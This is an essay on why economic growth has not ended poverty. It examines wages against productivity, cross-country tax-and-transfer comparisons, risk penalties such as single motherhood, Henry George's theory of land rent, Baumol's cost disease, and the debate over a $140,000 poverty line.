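The share of people in families headed by a single woman with children nearly doubled, from 6.2 to 11.9 percent, but the poverty rate in those families fell from 51.2 to 37.3 percent. Women became better educated and worked more, which offset much of the effect of the change in family types on poverty. The calculation treats these changes among women as separate from the change in family types, although some women may have worked more because they were raising children alone.

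Measured the same way, immigration had little effect on poverty. Between 1979 and 1999, the share of nonelderly people living in households headed by an immigrant doubled, from 6.0 to 12.1 percent. If poverty rates for immigrants and natives had stayed at their 1979 levels, that change would have raised the overall poverty rate from 12.3 to 12.5 percent. Higher poverty among immigrants added another 0.1 percentage points. If immigration also lowered the wages of people born in the United States, the true effect was larger.

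### Why output can rise faster than low pay

GDP per person grows when each worker produces more or when a larger share of the population works. Blank and Card show that it rose by 2.7 percent a year in both 1959–1969 and 1983–1989. In the first period, output per worker grew by 2.1 percent a year, which made large wage increases possible. In the second, output per worker grew by only 1.1 percent a year, and most of the growth in GDP per person came from more people having jobs.

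Income per person and income per family can also diverge. Between 1969 and 1989, average real income per person rose by 47 percent, while the median income of families, including people living alone, fell by 1.5 percent. Families had become smaller and more often had only one adult, so the same total income was divided among more households, and inequality also widened.

The choice between income per household and income per person has affected the debate over welfare. In a comment published with Blank and Card's study, the economist Frank Levy described how the writer Charles Murray changed position. Murray first used income per household, which had stagnated after 1973, as had the poverty rate, and concluded that growth was what reduced poverty. He later used income per person, which had kept growing, and blamed welfare for the lack of progress against poverty.

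Pay can also lag behind productivity, the value of what workers produce in an hour. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for higher wages, compared several inflation-adjusted measures from 1979 to 2013.

| Measure | Change, 1979–2013 |
|---|---|
| Output per hour, after depreciation | 63.5% |
| The same, adjusted with consumer prices | 43.4% |
| Average wage | 30.5% |
| Median hourly wage | 6.1% |
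| Hourly wage at the 10th percentile | −5.3% |

The first gap arose because the prices of what workers buy rose faster than the prices of everything the economy produces. Some of the remaining gain can go to health insurance and other benefits, or to the owners of capital, instead of to wages. The largest gap is between the average wage and the median. Annual wages rose by 137.7 percent for the top 1 percent and by 15.2 percent for the bottom 90 percent as a group.

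The institute's newer wage series is less bleak. It shows the median wage rising by 11.2 percent over the same 34 years. But the 10th-percentile wage fell by 1.8 percent, so low-paid workers gained nothing from rising productivity.

Income from property adds to the divergence. Equitable Growth's *U.S. income data for 2024* points out that the richest tenth of households own so much of the country's financial assets and private businesses that their share of income can rise even while other people's wages grow.

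### If wages had kept up with productivity

The Economic Policy Institute also simulated what poverty would have been in 2013 if wages had grown differently since 1979. For each worker in 2013, it found the wage of a worker at the same point in the 1979 distribution and raised it by a chosen rate. It then recalculated the market-income poverty rate for people under 65.

| Scenario | Market-income poverty, under 65, 2013 |
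|---|---|
| Actual | 19.5% |
| All wages grow as fast as the average wage | 17.9% |
| All wages grow as fast as productivity | 16.9% |
| The same, with working hours at their 2000 level | 15.3% |
| For comparison: actual rate after taxes and benefits | 12.1% |

If wages had grown in line with productivity, 7.1 million fewer people would have been poor. For the productivity scenarios, the institute used the 43.4 percent figure, adjusted for consumer prices. It assumed that employers would have hired the same people for the same hours at the higher wages and would not have raised prices, although some might have.

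Even with those favorable assumptions, 34 years of shared growth would have removed less than one-seventh of market-income poverty. According to the institute, only about 41 percent of poor adults aged 18 to 64 worked at all in 2013. Many of the others were disabled, studying or retired.

In the same study, the institute makes the much bolder claim that poverty would have disappeared in the mid-1980s if the relationship between GDP per person and official poverty from 1959 to 1973 had continued. But the straight line it fitted to those years gives an impossible poverty rate of −1.1 percent for 1986. The wage simulation is a better guide because a straight line assumes that each additional gain in GDP lifts as many people out of poverty as the last, when in fact the remaining poor are further below the poverty line and less likely to work.

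### Low wages since 2019

Low-paid workers have done much better recently. The Economic Policy Institute's *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled* finds that the real hourly wage at the 10th percentile rose by 15.0 percent between 2019 and 2025, twice as fast as the wage at the 90th. Employers were competing for workers as the economy recovered from the pandemic. Garcia and Glasner (2026), in *The Chart that Explains Work in America*, also credit long periods of low unemployment for broad wage growth and show that real wages have risen at every percentile they track since at least the mid-1990s.

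Low and median wages are still far below what they would be if they had grown as fast as productivity since 1979. In 2025 the 10th-percentile wage was $14.56 an hour rather than $21.04, and the median was $25.67 rather than $36.69.

The recent gains also stopped in 2025, when the 10th-percentile wage fell by 0.3 percent as unemployment rose. Average pay has weakened since, with real hourly earnings falling by 0.7 percent in the year to September 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics.

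Household incomes rose much less than low wages. Real median household income was 2.5 percent higher in 2025 than in 2019, according to Census figures that Contreras reports. In 2025 alone it rose by 2.6 percent, but income in the bottom tenth of households did not change significantly. The official poverty rate fell from 10.5 percent in 2019 to 10.2 percent in 2025.

That is less than the older regressions predict. Applying the post-1980 coefficients from Hoynes and colleagues to the rise in the median wage and the narrowing gap between it and lower wages gives a fall in poverty of about 1.2 percentage points. The comparison is rough because their equation uses the weekly pay of full-time men and covers only people under 65, and because higher unemployment in 2025 would have offset some of the fall. Still, it is a reason not to expect wage gains alone to reduce poverty by much.

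### What the regressions cannot show

Whatever changes wages and unemployment may also affect poverty directly. If a large factory closes, a region's wages fall and its poverty rises, but some families may become poor because the local school or bus service deteriorates as the tax base shrinks. In the regression, all of that increase in poverty would appear as an effect of lower wages. Blank and Card acknowledge that wages and unemployment are far from independent of other influences on family income.

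The median wage can also rise because the lowest-paid men lose their jobs, since Hoynes and colleagues measure it only among men who work full time. Poverty then rises along with the measured wage, which makes wage growth look less effective at reducing poverty than it is. The effect of women's employment is also hard to measure, because poverty itself may push women to find work.

Comparing regions shows why poverty rose more in one region than another, but it is less informative about why poverty changed in the country as a whole, because the year effects remove national changes, including most changes in federal benefits. Blank and Card also had no reliable regional data on benefits, so they had to assume that benefits had the same effect everywhere in a given year.

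Wages did not come close to doubling in any region in these studies. Blank and Card note that the effect of income on poverty depends on how many families are near the poverty line. They thought it reasonable to treat the effect as constant because the national poverty rate had stayed between 13 and 17 percent. That assumption would fail with much faster growth. If the median wage doubled, the full-period coefficient from Hoynes and colleagues would imply a fall in poverty of 10 percentage points. Their coefficient for 1967–1979 would imply a fall of 17 points, which is more than the entire nonelderly poverty rate in 2003.

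## Comparisons with other rich countries

Other rich countries use much the same technology as the United States, and most produce less per person, yet nearly all have less relative poverty. According to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, 18 percent of Americans had less than half the median disposable income in 2021. The average for member countries was 11.4 percent, and the rates in Czechia, Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Iceland were between 5 and 7 percent.

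The gap already existed around 2000. Burtless and Smeeding (2007), in *Poverty, Work, and Policy*, compared relative poverty rates in 21 countries for that period. They drew partly on Smeeding's *Poor People in Rich Nations* (2006) and used the Luxembourg Income Study, a database that puts national household surveys into a common form. The rate was 17.0 percent in the United States, 8.3 in Germany, 6.5 in Sweden and 5.4 in Finland. Only Mexico had a higher rate than the United States.

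### Before and after taxes and transfers

The Economic Policy Institute's *Reduction in poverty achieved by taxes and transfers* uses OECD data, mostly for 2016, to show how much of each country's market-income poverty the government removes. *America's poor are worse off than elsewhere*, on the website Confronting Poverty, gives OECD poverty rates based on disposable income. Dividing a country's disposable-income rate by the share of market-income poverty that remains after taxes and transfers gives a rough market-income rate. Denmark's disposable-income rate is 5.5 percent and the remaining share is 23.6 percent, so its market-income rate is roughly 23.3 percent.

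| | Poverty by market income | Share removed by taxes and transfers | Poverty by disposable income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 23.3% | 76.4% | 5.5% |
| Italy | 33.8% | 59.5% | 13.7% |
| Japan | 33.0% | 52.4% | 15.7% |
| South Korea | 19.6% | 11.1% | 17.4% |
| United States | 26.6% | 33.1% | 17.8% |
| Average of other countries | 27.1% | 60.5% | 10.7% |

The average row is approximate because the two sources cover slightly different sets of countries. The American estimate is close to the 26.8 percent that the institute reports directly in *U.S. poverty rate before and after taxes and transfers*.

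Before taxes and transfers, the United States has about as much poverty as the average rich country. After them, its poverty rate is 7 percentage points above the average, so the gap comes entirely from taxes and transfers. The American rate is 12.3 points higher than Denmark's, with 3.3 points of the difference coming from market incomes and 9.0 from taxes and transfers. South Korea has the lowest market-income poverty rate in the table, but its taxes and transfers reduce poverty so little that its final rate is almost as high as the American one.

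Market-income figures make countries with generous public pensions look worse than they are. A retired Dane with a good state pension and no savings counts as poor before transfers, and people who expect such a pension have less reason to save. Comparisons of working-age people mostly avoid this problem.

Gornick, Brady and colleagues (2024) studied people aged 25 to 59 who had no disability and no children at home, in *Poverty and poverty reduction among non-elderly, nondisabled, childless adults in affluent countries*. By market income, 13 percent of this group were poor in the United States, less than in Canada, according to the Hamilton Project's *Poverty and poverty reduction in cross national perspective*. Taxes and transfers reduced the American rate by 19 percent, to about 10.5 percent. They reduced poverty by 35 to 37 percent in Canada and the United Kingdom, and by 59 to 66 percent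 in Czechia, Finland, Ireland and the Netherlands.

Gornick and colleagues chose these six countries largely because they did better than the United States. They left out Germany, which reduced poverty in this group less than the United States did, and Italy and Spain, which had more poverty after taxes and transfers. American childless adults therefore do badly compared with those in the best-performing countries, but they don't do the worst among rich countries.

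### People whom markets do not pay

People earn market income from their work and property. Children have neither to sell, and many old or disabled people have little. Someone who looks after a sick parent does useful work that no employer pays for. These people depend on relatives, their own savings or transfers. Smeeding notes that countries differ in how much working-age adults rely on earnings, family and government to stay out of poverty.

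Relatives can share only what they have, and employers do not raise a worker's pay when the worker has a child. To compare households of different sizes, the Luxembourg Income Study usually divides household income by the square root of the number of people. On that scale, a couple with two children needs about $70,700 to live as well as a childless couple does on $50,000. A child allowance covers part of the difference. Without one, some families become poor when a child is born, even though their earnings have not changed.

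In the United States in 2025, the official poverty rate was 13.4 percent for children, 9.2 percent for people aged 18 to 64 and 9.8 percent for people aged 65 or over, according to the Congressional Research Service. The country has about 72 million children and 62 million people aged 65 or over, so roughly 28 percent of the poor were children, 54 percent were aged 18 to 64 and 18 percent were 65 or over.

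| Workers in the family | Poor people | Share of all the poor | Poverty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 million | 53% | 30.8% |
| Part-time or part-year only | 9.9 million | 29% | 22.8% |
| One full-time, year-round | 6.0 million | 17% | 4.3% |
| Two or more full-time, year-round | 0.3 million | 1% | 0.3% |

Higher hourly pay could directly help the 47 percent of the poor who had a worker in the family (counting people who live alone as families of one), though many of them also needed more hours. Nearly 70 percent of people in families without a worker were not poor, and many of them were retirees with Social Security or savings. A lack of earnings leads to poverty mainly when people have no adequate substitute, and older Americans have one much more reliably than younger ones.

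### One line for every country

Because the US median income is high, an American can count as relatively poor on an income that would be above Italy's poverty line. Wikipedia's *Welfare's effect on poverty* gives poverty rates using the same absolute line for every country, 40 percent of the US median, but the figures are more than 20 years old.

| | Absolute poverty by market income | Absolute poverty by disposable income | Relative poverty by disposable income |
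|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 15.2% | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| Denmark | 26.4% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Belgium | 26.8% | 6.0% | 4.1% |
| Canada | 22.5% | 6.5% | 11.9% |
| United Kingdom | 16.8% | 8.7% | 8.2% |
| France | 36.1% | 9.8% | 6.1% |
| United States | 21.0% | 11.7% | 15.1% |
| Australia | 23.3% | 11.9% | 9.2% |
| Italy | 30.7% | 14.3% | 9.1% |

The United States has the highest relative poverty in the table, but less absolute poverty than Italy and about as much as Australia. The first column also reflects high American incomes, since only Germany and the United Kingdom have lower rates there. But taxes and transfers removed 44 percent of absolute poverty in the United States, the smallest share in the table, compared with 78 percent in Denmark. Americans were less likely than Danes to be below the absolute poverty line before taxes and transfers, but twice as likely afterward.

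The result is similar for more recent incomes. Kenworthy (2025), in *The Good Society*, compares households at the 10th percentile of income, adjusting for prices. In 2019, an American household of three at that percentile had about $26,000 after taxes and transfers, slightly less than similar households in some other rich countries but about $7,000 less than those in the leading ones.

Cash incomes leave out public services such as health care and child care, which Kenworthy says are more plentiful in other rich countries. But many Europeans pay high taxes on what they buy. Garfinkel, Rainwater and Smeeding (2006), in *A Re-examination of Welfare States and Inequality in Rich Nations*, show that counting both changes the comparison with Europe. Kenworthy's price adjustment already allows for consumption taxes. Kenworthy reports that the United States also did badly on a survey-based index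 for 2005 that covers problems such as unpaid bills, overcrowding and homes that people could not afford to heat.

### Low benefits and low pay

Social spending and low pay both predict poverty across countries. Burtless and Smeeding found that differences in social spending statistically account for 82 percent of the differences in poverty among people under 65 in 13 countries. In 12 of those countries, differences in the share of full-time workers earning less than 65 percent of the median account for 86 percent. The United States had the largest share of these low-paid workers.

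Countries with few low-paid workers must also tend to spend more on benefits, because two unrelated factors could not each account for more than 80 percent of the same differences. Strong unions could explain both, by raising low wages and by supporting parties that expand benefits. A dozen countries are too few to separate these influences, and none of these comparisons isolates the effect of unions.

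The case for benefits is stronger for the poorest households. In *Social spending and poverty* (2010), Kenworthy finds that the poorest tenth of households earn almost the same in the United States, Denmark and Sweden, so the differences in their total incomes come mainly from government. Low pay probably matters more for families near the relative poverty line, who usually have some work. Gornick and colleagues recommend higher minimum wages and wider coverage by collective agreements, as well as larger transfers.

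Kenworthy discusses studies by the economists Willem Adema, Maxime Ladaique and Price Fishback, who argue that the United States matches or exceeds the Nordic countries in social spending. They count American tax breaks as social spending and subtract the tax that Danes and Swedes pay on their benefits. But a tax break gives little to a household that owes little tax, so countries with equal totals can leave the poor with very different incomes.

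City Journal's *America's surprisingly effective welfare state* (2024) cites a World Inequality Lab estimate that the United States redistributes a larger share of national income to the poorer half of its population than European countries do. Many people in the poorer half are not poor, so a large transfer to that half may not reduce poverty much. The article also argues that the largest welfare states tax low-paid work so heavily that the poorest full-time workers pay in more than they receive. Gornick and colleagues found that income taxes and social contributions push more childless adults into poverty in the United States than in their six comparison countries. Their figures leave out taxes on spending, which are central to City Journal's argument.

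### Single parents and other risks

A common explanation for American poverty is that too many children grow up with one parent. Brady, Finnigan and Hübgen (2017), in *Rethinking the risks of poverty*, tested this by separating how common a risk is, which they call its prevalence, from how much it raises the chance of being poor, which they call its penalty. They studied four risks in 29 rich countries, among people in households whose main earner was under 65:

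- having a single mother as the head of the household
- having a main earner without an upper secondary education, such as a high school diploma
- having a main earner younger than 25
- having nobody in the household with a job

For each country, the study estimated the penalty attached to each of four risks, meaning how much that risk raised the probability of relative poverty when the other risks and several household characteristics were held constant. In the United States, the penalty was 14.3 percentage points for single motherhood and 16.4 points for low education. No other country had a low-education penalty above 11.7 points. The four American penalties add up to 91.4 points, compared with an average of 50.7 points across the 29 countries.

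About 25 percent of Americans in the study had at least one of the risks, compared with about 30 percent of people in the average country. Single motherhood was more common in the United States than in most of the other countries, but it affected only 8.8 percent of people. Brady and colleagues then recalculated the 2013 US poverty rate with other prevalences or penalties.

| Change to the United States | Predicted poverty rate |
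|---|---|
| None | 16.1% |
| Single motherhood as common as in the median country | 15.4% |
| Median penalty for single motherhood | 15.3% |
| All four risks as common as in the median country | 16.8% |
| Median penalties for all four risks | 13.0% |
| All four risks as common as in the US in 1970 | 22.2% |

If the United States had no single-mother households, its predicted poverty rate would fall by 0.088 × 14.3, or about 1.3 points, to 14.8 percent. That would still be the second-highest rate among the 29 countries. People's Policy Project's *US children in two parent families have high poverty rates* (2018) similarly reports that even American children with two parents at home are poorer than children in other developed countries.

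Lower penalties would reduce American poverty more than lower prevalences would, but even median penalties for all four risks would leave most of the gap between the American rate and the average of 9.3 percent. Americans with none of these risks must therefore also be poor more often than their counterparts in other rich countries. For single motherhood alone, a median prevalence and a median penalty would have almost the same effect on the poverty rate.

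The definition of a penalty also affects the result. In the United Kingdom, people in single-mother households are more likely to be poor than others, but the estimated penalty is negative because the model holds employment constant. If a mother can't take a job because she has nobody to share the child care, the model attributes her poverty to joblessness, so it may understate how much raising children alone contributes to poverty.

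Some scholars worry that reducing the penalty for a risk would make the risk more common. Brady and colleagues found little sign of this. Across countries, the correlation between penalty and prevalence was −0.18 for single motherhood, −0.24 for low education and −0.11 for joblessness, and it was positive for young households. But with 29 countries, a correlation weaker than about 0.37 in either direction can't be distinguished from chance, so the data don't rule out a moderate effect.

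The study also measured generosity by the share of disposable income that comes from public transfers. The model predicts that poverty in the United States would be about 2 points lower if the country raised this share to the average, and about 5.5 points lower if it matched Denmark, which had the highest share in the study. Raising the share to the average would close less than a third of the 7-point poverty gap between the United States and the average country. Countries with more generous transfers had smaller penalties for joblessness and low education, but not for single motherhood.

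### Immigration

Immigrants are more likely to be poor than other Americans, but they are too few to explain the gap. In 2003, immigrants made up 17.4 percent of the poor under 65, according to Hoynes and colleagues. Among people under 65 born in the United States, the official poverty rate was 11.8 percent, one percentage point below the overall rate.

Canada and Australia had larger shares of children born to immigrants than the United States around 2000. Yet Burtless and Smeeding found a child poverty rate of 14.9 percent in both countries, compared with 21.9 percent in the United States. This suggests that immigration doesn't explain the higher U.S. rate, but it is limited evidence because Canada and Australia select many of their immigrants for education and skills.

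### What some twenty countries can prove

These comparisons show that a rich country can have little relative poverty without having unusually few single parents, immigrants or people with little education. They cannot show that adopting Danish benefits would lower the US poverty rate to Denmark's, because the two countries also differ in their unions, schools, housing and much else. Adding data from later years for the same 20 countries provides few new cases.

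Poverty rates based on market income do not show how much poverty a country would have without benefits, because people would work and live differently. For this reason, Gornick and colleagues call their method a simple accounting technique.

The type of benefit matters too. *The Material Consequences of Welfare States* (Scruggs and Allan, 2005) studied 16 rich countries in the last quarter of the twentieth century. Countries whose social insurance was more generous overall had less absolute and relative poverty, but more generous unemployment benefits made no systematic difference.

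### Growth without less poverty in Europe

In 2000, the European Union adopted the Lisbon Strategy, a plan to increase growth, employment and social cohesion. Output per person and employment both rose before the financial crisis of 2008. But Cantillon (2011), in *The Paradox of the Social Investment State*, finds that the share of working-age people below the European relative poverty line of 60 percent of median income did not fall.

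Between 2004 and 2008, the share of working-age people in households where every adult worked all year rose from 44 to 48 percent. The share in households where nobody worked fell only from 13 to 12 percent. Most new jobs went to households that already had a worker. When a second earner takes a job, that household's income rises, and if this happens often enough, median income and the poverty line rise too.

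The poverty rate in jobless households rose from about 37 to 39 percent. Poor people in these households therefore made up about 4.8 percent of all working-age people at the start (13 percent × 37 percent) and about 4.7 percent at the end. The number of jobless households fell slightly, but this made almost no difference because those that remained were poorer relative to everyone else.

Cantillon points to less adequate benefits for people without work as a reason. Governments had also shifted spending toward child care, parental leave and other help for working parents, which middle-income and richer families used more. Studies by the OECD, Brandolini and Smeeding, and Kenworthy, which Cantillon cites, also found that tax and benefit systems had become less effective at reducing poverty. Bad jobs do not seem to be the main reason, because poverty among people with work changed little in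 most countries, although it rose from 4 to 7 percent in Germany between 2000 and 2008.

The evidence covers only a few years, and Cantillon warns that changes of less than three percentage points may be statistical noise. Poverty might also have been higher without the new jobs, since changes in the population, trade and technology could have raised it. The real incomes of the poor may also have risen while the relative rate stayed the same. Still, the figures show that relative poverty can remain unchanged through several years of growth and rising employment.

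In Kenworthy's data, which track absolute incomes over a longer period, real income at the 10th percentile in the United States rose by only about $6,000 between 1979 and 2019. In many rich countries, the earnings of poor households grew little over those decades, and their incomes rose mainly because transfers did. Some of those transfers rose automatically because the law tied pensions or unemployment benefits to average wages. Under such rules, growth can raise the incomes of people without jobs even without new legislation. Most American benefits other than Social Security rise at most in line with prices.

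### Whether generous transfers slow growth

Transfers that reduce work and investment may help the poor now but leave them worse off later. In *Public insurance and the least well-off*, Kenworthy accepts that any program that lets people live without a job will cause some of them to work less, and that taxes will discourage some investment. At some level of generosity, the harm must exceed the benefit. The disagreement is over whether rich countries have reached that level.

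The higher output of the United States fits the view that generous benefits hold back the economy. Kenworthy replies that countries with generous benefits have done as well as the United States on employment and economic growth. The American record also fits poorly with the idea that benefits kept the poor from working. Poor households worked more hours during the expansions of the 1980s and 1990s, but not during the expansion of 2001 to 2007, although the welfare reform of 1996 had strengthened the incentive to take a job. Single mothers, the main target of the reform, did work more.

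Cantillon finds that most rich European countries also have low relative poverty. This is weak evidence that redistribution is harmless, because rich countries can afford more of it. Growth rates depend on so many other things that a comparison of 20 or 30 countries could easily miss a small effect.

Even a small reduction in growth from transfers would matter over a long enough period. In the leading countries, households at the 10th percentile have about 27 percent more income than their American counterparts. If all of that advantage came from transfers, and the transfers slowed income growth by half a percentage point a year, the American households would take nearly 50 years to catch up, or about 24 years if the transfers slowed growth by a full point.

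## Prices, rents and rising needs

A higher income relieves hardship only if the household can buy more of what it lacks. If rents, medical bills and child care fees rise as fast as pay, much of the gain goes to landlords and to providers of medical care and child care. Some writers think this is why poverty has persisted despite so much growth.

### Henry George on land

Henry George's *Progress and Poverty* (1879) is the classic statement of this view. George, a San Francisco journalist, recalled that people had expected labor-saving inventions to make poverty "a thing of the past". He blamed the ownership of land for poverty's persistence. George used "rent" to mean payment for the land itself, not for any building on it.

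The argument begins with a rule from the economist David Ricardo. The rent of a piece of land equals what people can produce on it minus what the same labor and capital would produce on the worst land in use, which costs nothing. Nobody will work for less than they could make on the free land, and competition prevents them from getting more. This gives

wages + interest = produce − rent

where interest is the return to capital. Pay therefore depends on what people could produce on the worst land in use, even if they produce much more where they are.

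In the chapter *The Effect of Improvements in the Arts Upon the Distribution of Wealth*, George extends his argument to labor-saving inventions. He argues that people always want more, so they use the labor an invention saves to produce more. This takes more land, so they move onto poorer land. In his example, the worst land in use is rated 20, and an invention then cuts the labor and capital needed for any task by a tenth. Land rated 18 now yields as much as land rated 20 did before (18 ÷ 0.9 = 20). If people spread onto it, wages and interest stay at 20. A plot rated 30 now yields 33.3, and its rent rises from 10 to 13.3, so the landowner gets the whole gain.

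The result depends on how much land of each quality there is. If there is enough land rated 19 for everyone, wages and interest rise to about 21. If there is too little land even at 18, wages and interest fall. In the extreme case where machines need no workers, George concluded that "rent would take everything" and that people without land would live on the charity of landowners. He proposed taxing away the rent of land.

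George pointed to the California gold rush of 1849. While anyone could dig without paying an owner, cooks in San Francisco restaurants earned $500 a month. Wages fell once the free deposits ran out and owners controlled the remaining mines and farmland. The example supports the idea that pay depends on what people could earn elsewhere, but it does not show that landowners take every gain.

In the long run, rising rents have not absorbed the gains from growth. US median income, adjusted for prices, more than quadrupled between 1939 and 2023. Henry George expected people to want much more land as they grew richer, partly to produce finer food. But food now takes a far smaller share of their budgets, and farmers get more from each acre. Cars and railroads also brought more land within reach of city jobs.

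The argument works better for housing in cities that build little, but even there, rent need not absorb the whole increase in income. Suppose a city cannot add any homes and every household spends 30 percent of its income on rent. If all incomes double, rents double. A household that had $3,000 a month and paid $900 in rent now has $6,000 and pays $1,800. It lives in the same apartment but has $4,200 left after rent instead of $2,100.

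Growth can make some people poorer in absolute terms if their incomes do not rise and they compete with richer people for the same homes. For example, a disabled tenant with an income of $1,500 a month and a rent of $700 has $800 left for everything else. If the rent doubles because other people in the city have become richer, the tenant has only $100 left.

### A country short of air

A July 2024 essay on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions, raised George's puzzle again. Its author argued that productivity has risen about a hundredfold since most people were farmers, yet some people in rich countries still work 60 hours a week for abusive bosses because they cannot afford to stop. By this standard, people can be poor no matter how many clothes or phones they own.

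In a thought experiment that supports this point, the government of an imaginary country gives a huge apartment, good food and free transport to everyone who needs them. But the air is mostly carbon dioxide, and people have to buy oxygen. The poorest work 60 hours a week to pay for it. They avoid exercise, and parents take shallow breaths so that their children will have enough. A hunter-gatherer with no shoes would seem rich to them, because the hunter-gatherer's air is free.

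The example shows that plenty of everything else cannot make up for the lack of one necessity. The author also makes a much stronger claim that some force restores poverty whenever people become more productive. The essay suggests that landlords would raise rents by the amount of a basic income, and that towns that depend on revenue from fines would fine people more. It also mentions expensive college credentials and legal limits on housing and child care. The author doubts that these examples are a full explanation, but still expects the unknown force to keep a basic income from ending poverty.

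Readers objected that working hours have fallen, from about 2,000 a year per American worker in 1950 to about 1,760. They also said that fewer than a tenth of American workers work 60 hours a week, and that those who do tend to earn more than average. Some people work long hours to buy luxuries, so long hours are not always a sign of desperation. Defenders of the essay replied that many jobs offer 40 hours or nothing, and that families with little left after the bills have less choice than their spending suggests.

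American poverty figures also fit the essay's argument poorly. In 2025, more than half of the officially poor lived in families where nobody worked, so overwork cannot be their main problem. Absolute poverty has fallen by more than nine-tenths since 1939, so any force restoring poverty is too weak to show up in that series. Relative poverty did persist, but its rising threshold explains that without such a force.

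Other readers pointed to European countries where people without jobs can still house their children and send them to decent schools. In Denmark, taxes and transfers remove about three-quarters of relative market-income poverty. That would be hard to explain if landlords captured every payment. A basic income would raise rents by its full amount only if the number of homes were fixed and tenants spent all the extra money on housing. Tenants could also move to a cheaper city and keep receiving a national payment.

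The essay is more persuasive about scarce necessities than about a general law. Consumer price indexes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics show that some necessities have become much more expensive relative to manufactured goods since 2000.

| | Approximate change in US prices, 2000–2024 |
|---|---|
| Rent | +130% |
| Medical care | +115% |
| Day care and preschool | more than +100% |
| All consumer prices | +82% |
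| New vehicles | +25% |
| Clothing | almost none |
| Televisions | more than −95% |

Over the same years, the average hourly pay of workers who are not managers rose by about 115 percent. Pay rose faster than prices in general and kept up with the price of medical care, but rose more slowly than rents. The price indexes adjust for improvements in quality, so the figure for televisions does not mean that a typical new set costs a twentieth of what it did.

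### Scarce housing

*The Poverty Line is Not $140,000* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2025), by the economist Jeremy Horpedahl, puts the median US rent in 2024 at $1,487 a month including utilities, or $17,844 a year. That would take 56 percent of the income of a family of four at the official poverty line, and 59 percent of the pre-tax pay of a full-time worker at the 10th percentile of wages in 2025. Many poor families pay less than the median rent because they receive subsidies, live in smaller homes or share with relatives.

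Because poor households spend this much of their budgets on rent, rent increases raise their cost of living more. Suppose rents go up by 130 percent and all other prices by 65 percent. The cost of living rises by about 98 percent for a household that spends half its budget on rent, but by about 81 percent for one that spends a quarter. A single national price index does not show this difference, and neither does an absolute poverty line that rises with that index.

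The U.S. government's two poverty measures differ most where homes are expensive. The threshold for the Supplemental Poverty Measure (SPM) varies with local housing costs. In 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, the SPM rate was 4.8 percentage points higher than the official rate in the West and 2.6 points higher in the Northeast. The two rates did not differ significantly in the Midwest, where housing is cheapest. But the SPM rate was also 2.0 points higher in the South, where housing costs less than the national average, so rents do not explain the whole gap.

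The differences between cities are larger. Economist Writing Every Day gives SPM thresholds for a renting family of four of almost $60,000 in San Jose, $45,000 in New York and $35,000 in Little Rock. In San Jose, 45 percent of renters spend at least 30 percent of their income on housing.

Land is scarce in such cities partly because of the law. The Washington Examiner's *The poverty line is not $100,000* blames zoning rules that restrict building and often require large homes. These rules may prevent builders from providing the small, cheap apartments that some families would accept.

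Some of the extra spending on housing buys more space. In the Noahpinion post *The "$140,000 poverty line" is very silly*, the economics writer Noah Smith reports that four-person households had 524 square feet per person in 2020. In 1960, even new homes averaged 435 square feet per person across all households, and older homes were smaller. The added space is a greater gain for families who wanted it than for those who would have preferred a lower rent.

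### Services that stay slow

Some services become more expensive because other things become easier to produce. The economist William Baumol described this in the 1960s, using live music as an example. Performing a string quartet takes four players as long as it did in Beethoven's time, but their pay has to keep up with pay in other jobs or they will leave. Economists call the result Baumol's cost disease.

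Suppose a factory worker makes 10 lamps an hour and a child care worker looks after four children. Both earn $20 an hour, so labor costs $2 per lamp and $5 per child for each hour of care. New machines then let the factory worker make 20 lamps an hour, and the factory doubles the worker's pay to $40. The child care center has to pay $40 as well to keep its staff. Labor still costs $2 per lamp, but the labor cost of an hour of care rises to $10 per child.

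Care has become twice as expensive relative to lamps, although nobody has become worse at providing it. The factory worker can still buy four hours of care with an hour's pay, and twice as many lamps as before. Cost disease leaves care affordable for people whose wages rise with the average, but not for someone whose income stays at $20 while the price of care doubles.

In the price indexes, the price of medical care rose about as much as hourly pay, which fits this account but does not prove it. Limits on who may practice medicine, weak competition among hospitals and the way insurance works can also raise prices. Spending on health care also rises when treatments improve, which is not the same as inflation.

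### When a luxury becomes a necessity

A good can become necessary without becoming more expensive. When few people had cars, shops and employers had to be where people could walk or take a streetcar. Once most families drove, bus routes lost passengers, and shops and jobs spread out, so people without cars could reach fewer of them. The price of new vehicles has risen much less than other prices since 2000, but a family that once needed no car now has to pay for one, along with fuel, insurance and repairs. More than 80 percent of four-person households had at least two vehicles in 2022, according to Noahpinion.

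Telephones and internet service followed a similar path. Employers now take applications online, and schools send messages to parents' phones. Unlike the official poverty threshold, the SPM threshold reflects spending on both services. Wolfers (2026), in *Is Brooklyn a Luxury Good?*, asks whether a poverty line should count the internet bill. The argument for counting it is that people without internet service may be unable to find work, but the objection is that a line that adds each new convenience will eventually describe an ordinary standard of living instead of a minimum.

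Price indexes do not capture this change well because they follow the prices of what people buy. A cheaper phone lowers the index, but the loss of the last pay phone does not raise it.

### The $140,000 poverty line

In November 2025, the investment strategist Michael Green brought these complaints together in a widely read article, *The Valley of Death* (Green, 2025). He called the official poverty line a lie and argued that a family of four needed about $140,000 a year.

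Green reached that figure in two ways. The first was to update the official line's multiplier of three, which comes from families spending a third of their income on food in 1955. Green put the share now spent on food at home at 5 to 7 percent and concluded that the multiplier should be 16. (Multiplying a third of the official line of $31,200 by 16 actually gives $166,400, while multiplying it by 14 gives about $146,000.) The second was to add up a budget for two working parents with two children in New Jersey. The last column below replaces some items in that budget with lower figures from Green's critics.

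| Yearly cost | Green | Lower figure |
|---|---|---|
| Child care | $32,773 | about $20,000, typical of Texas and Florida |
| Housing | $23,267 | $17,844, the median US rent |
| Food | $14,717 | about $12,000, the government's Thrifty Food Plan |
| Transportation | $14,828 | same |
| Health care | $10,567 | same |
| Other essentials | $21,857 | $13,047, leaving out "civic engagement" |
| Total before taxes | $118,009 | about $88,000 |

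Green then added about $18,500 in taxes to reach $136,500. The "civic engagement" item of $8,810 covers entertainment, pets, hobbies, reading and education.

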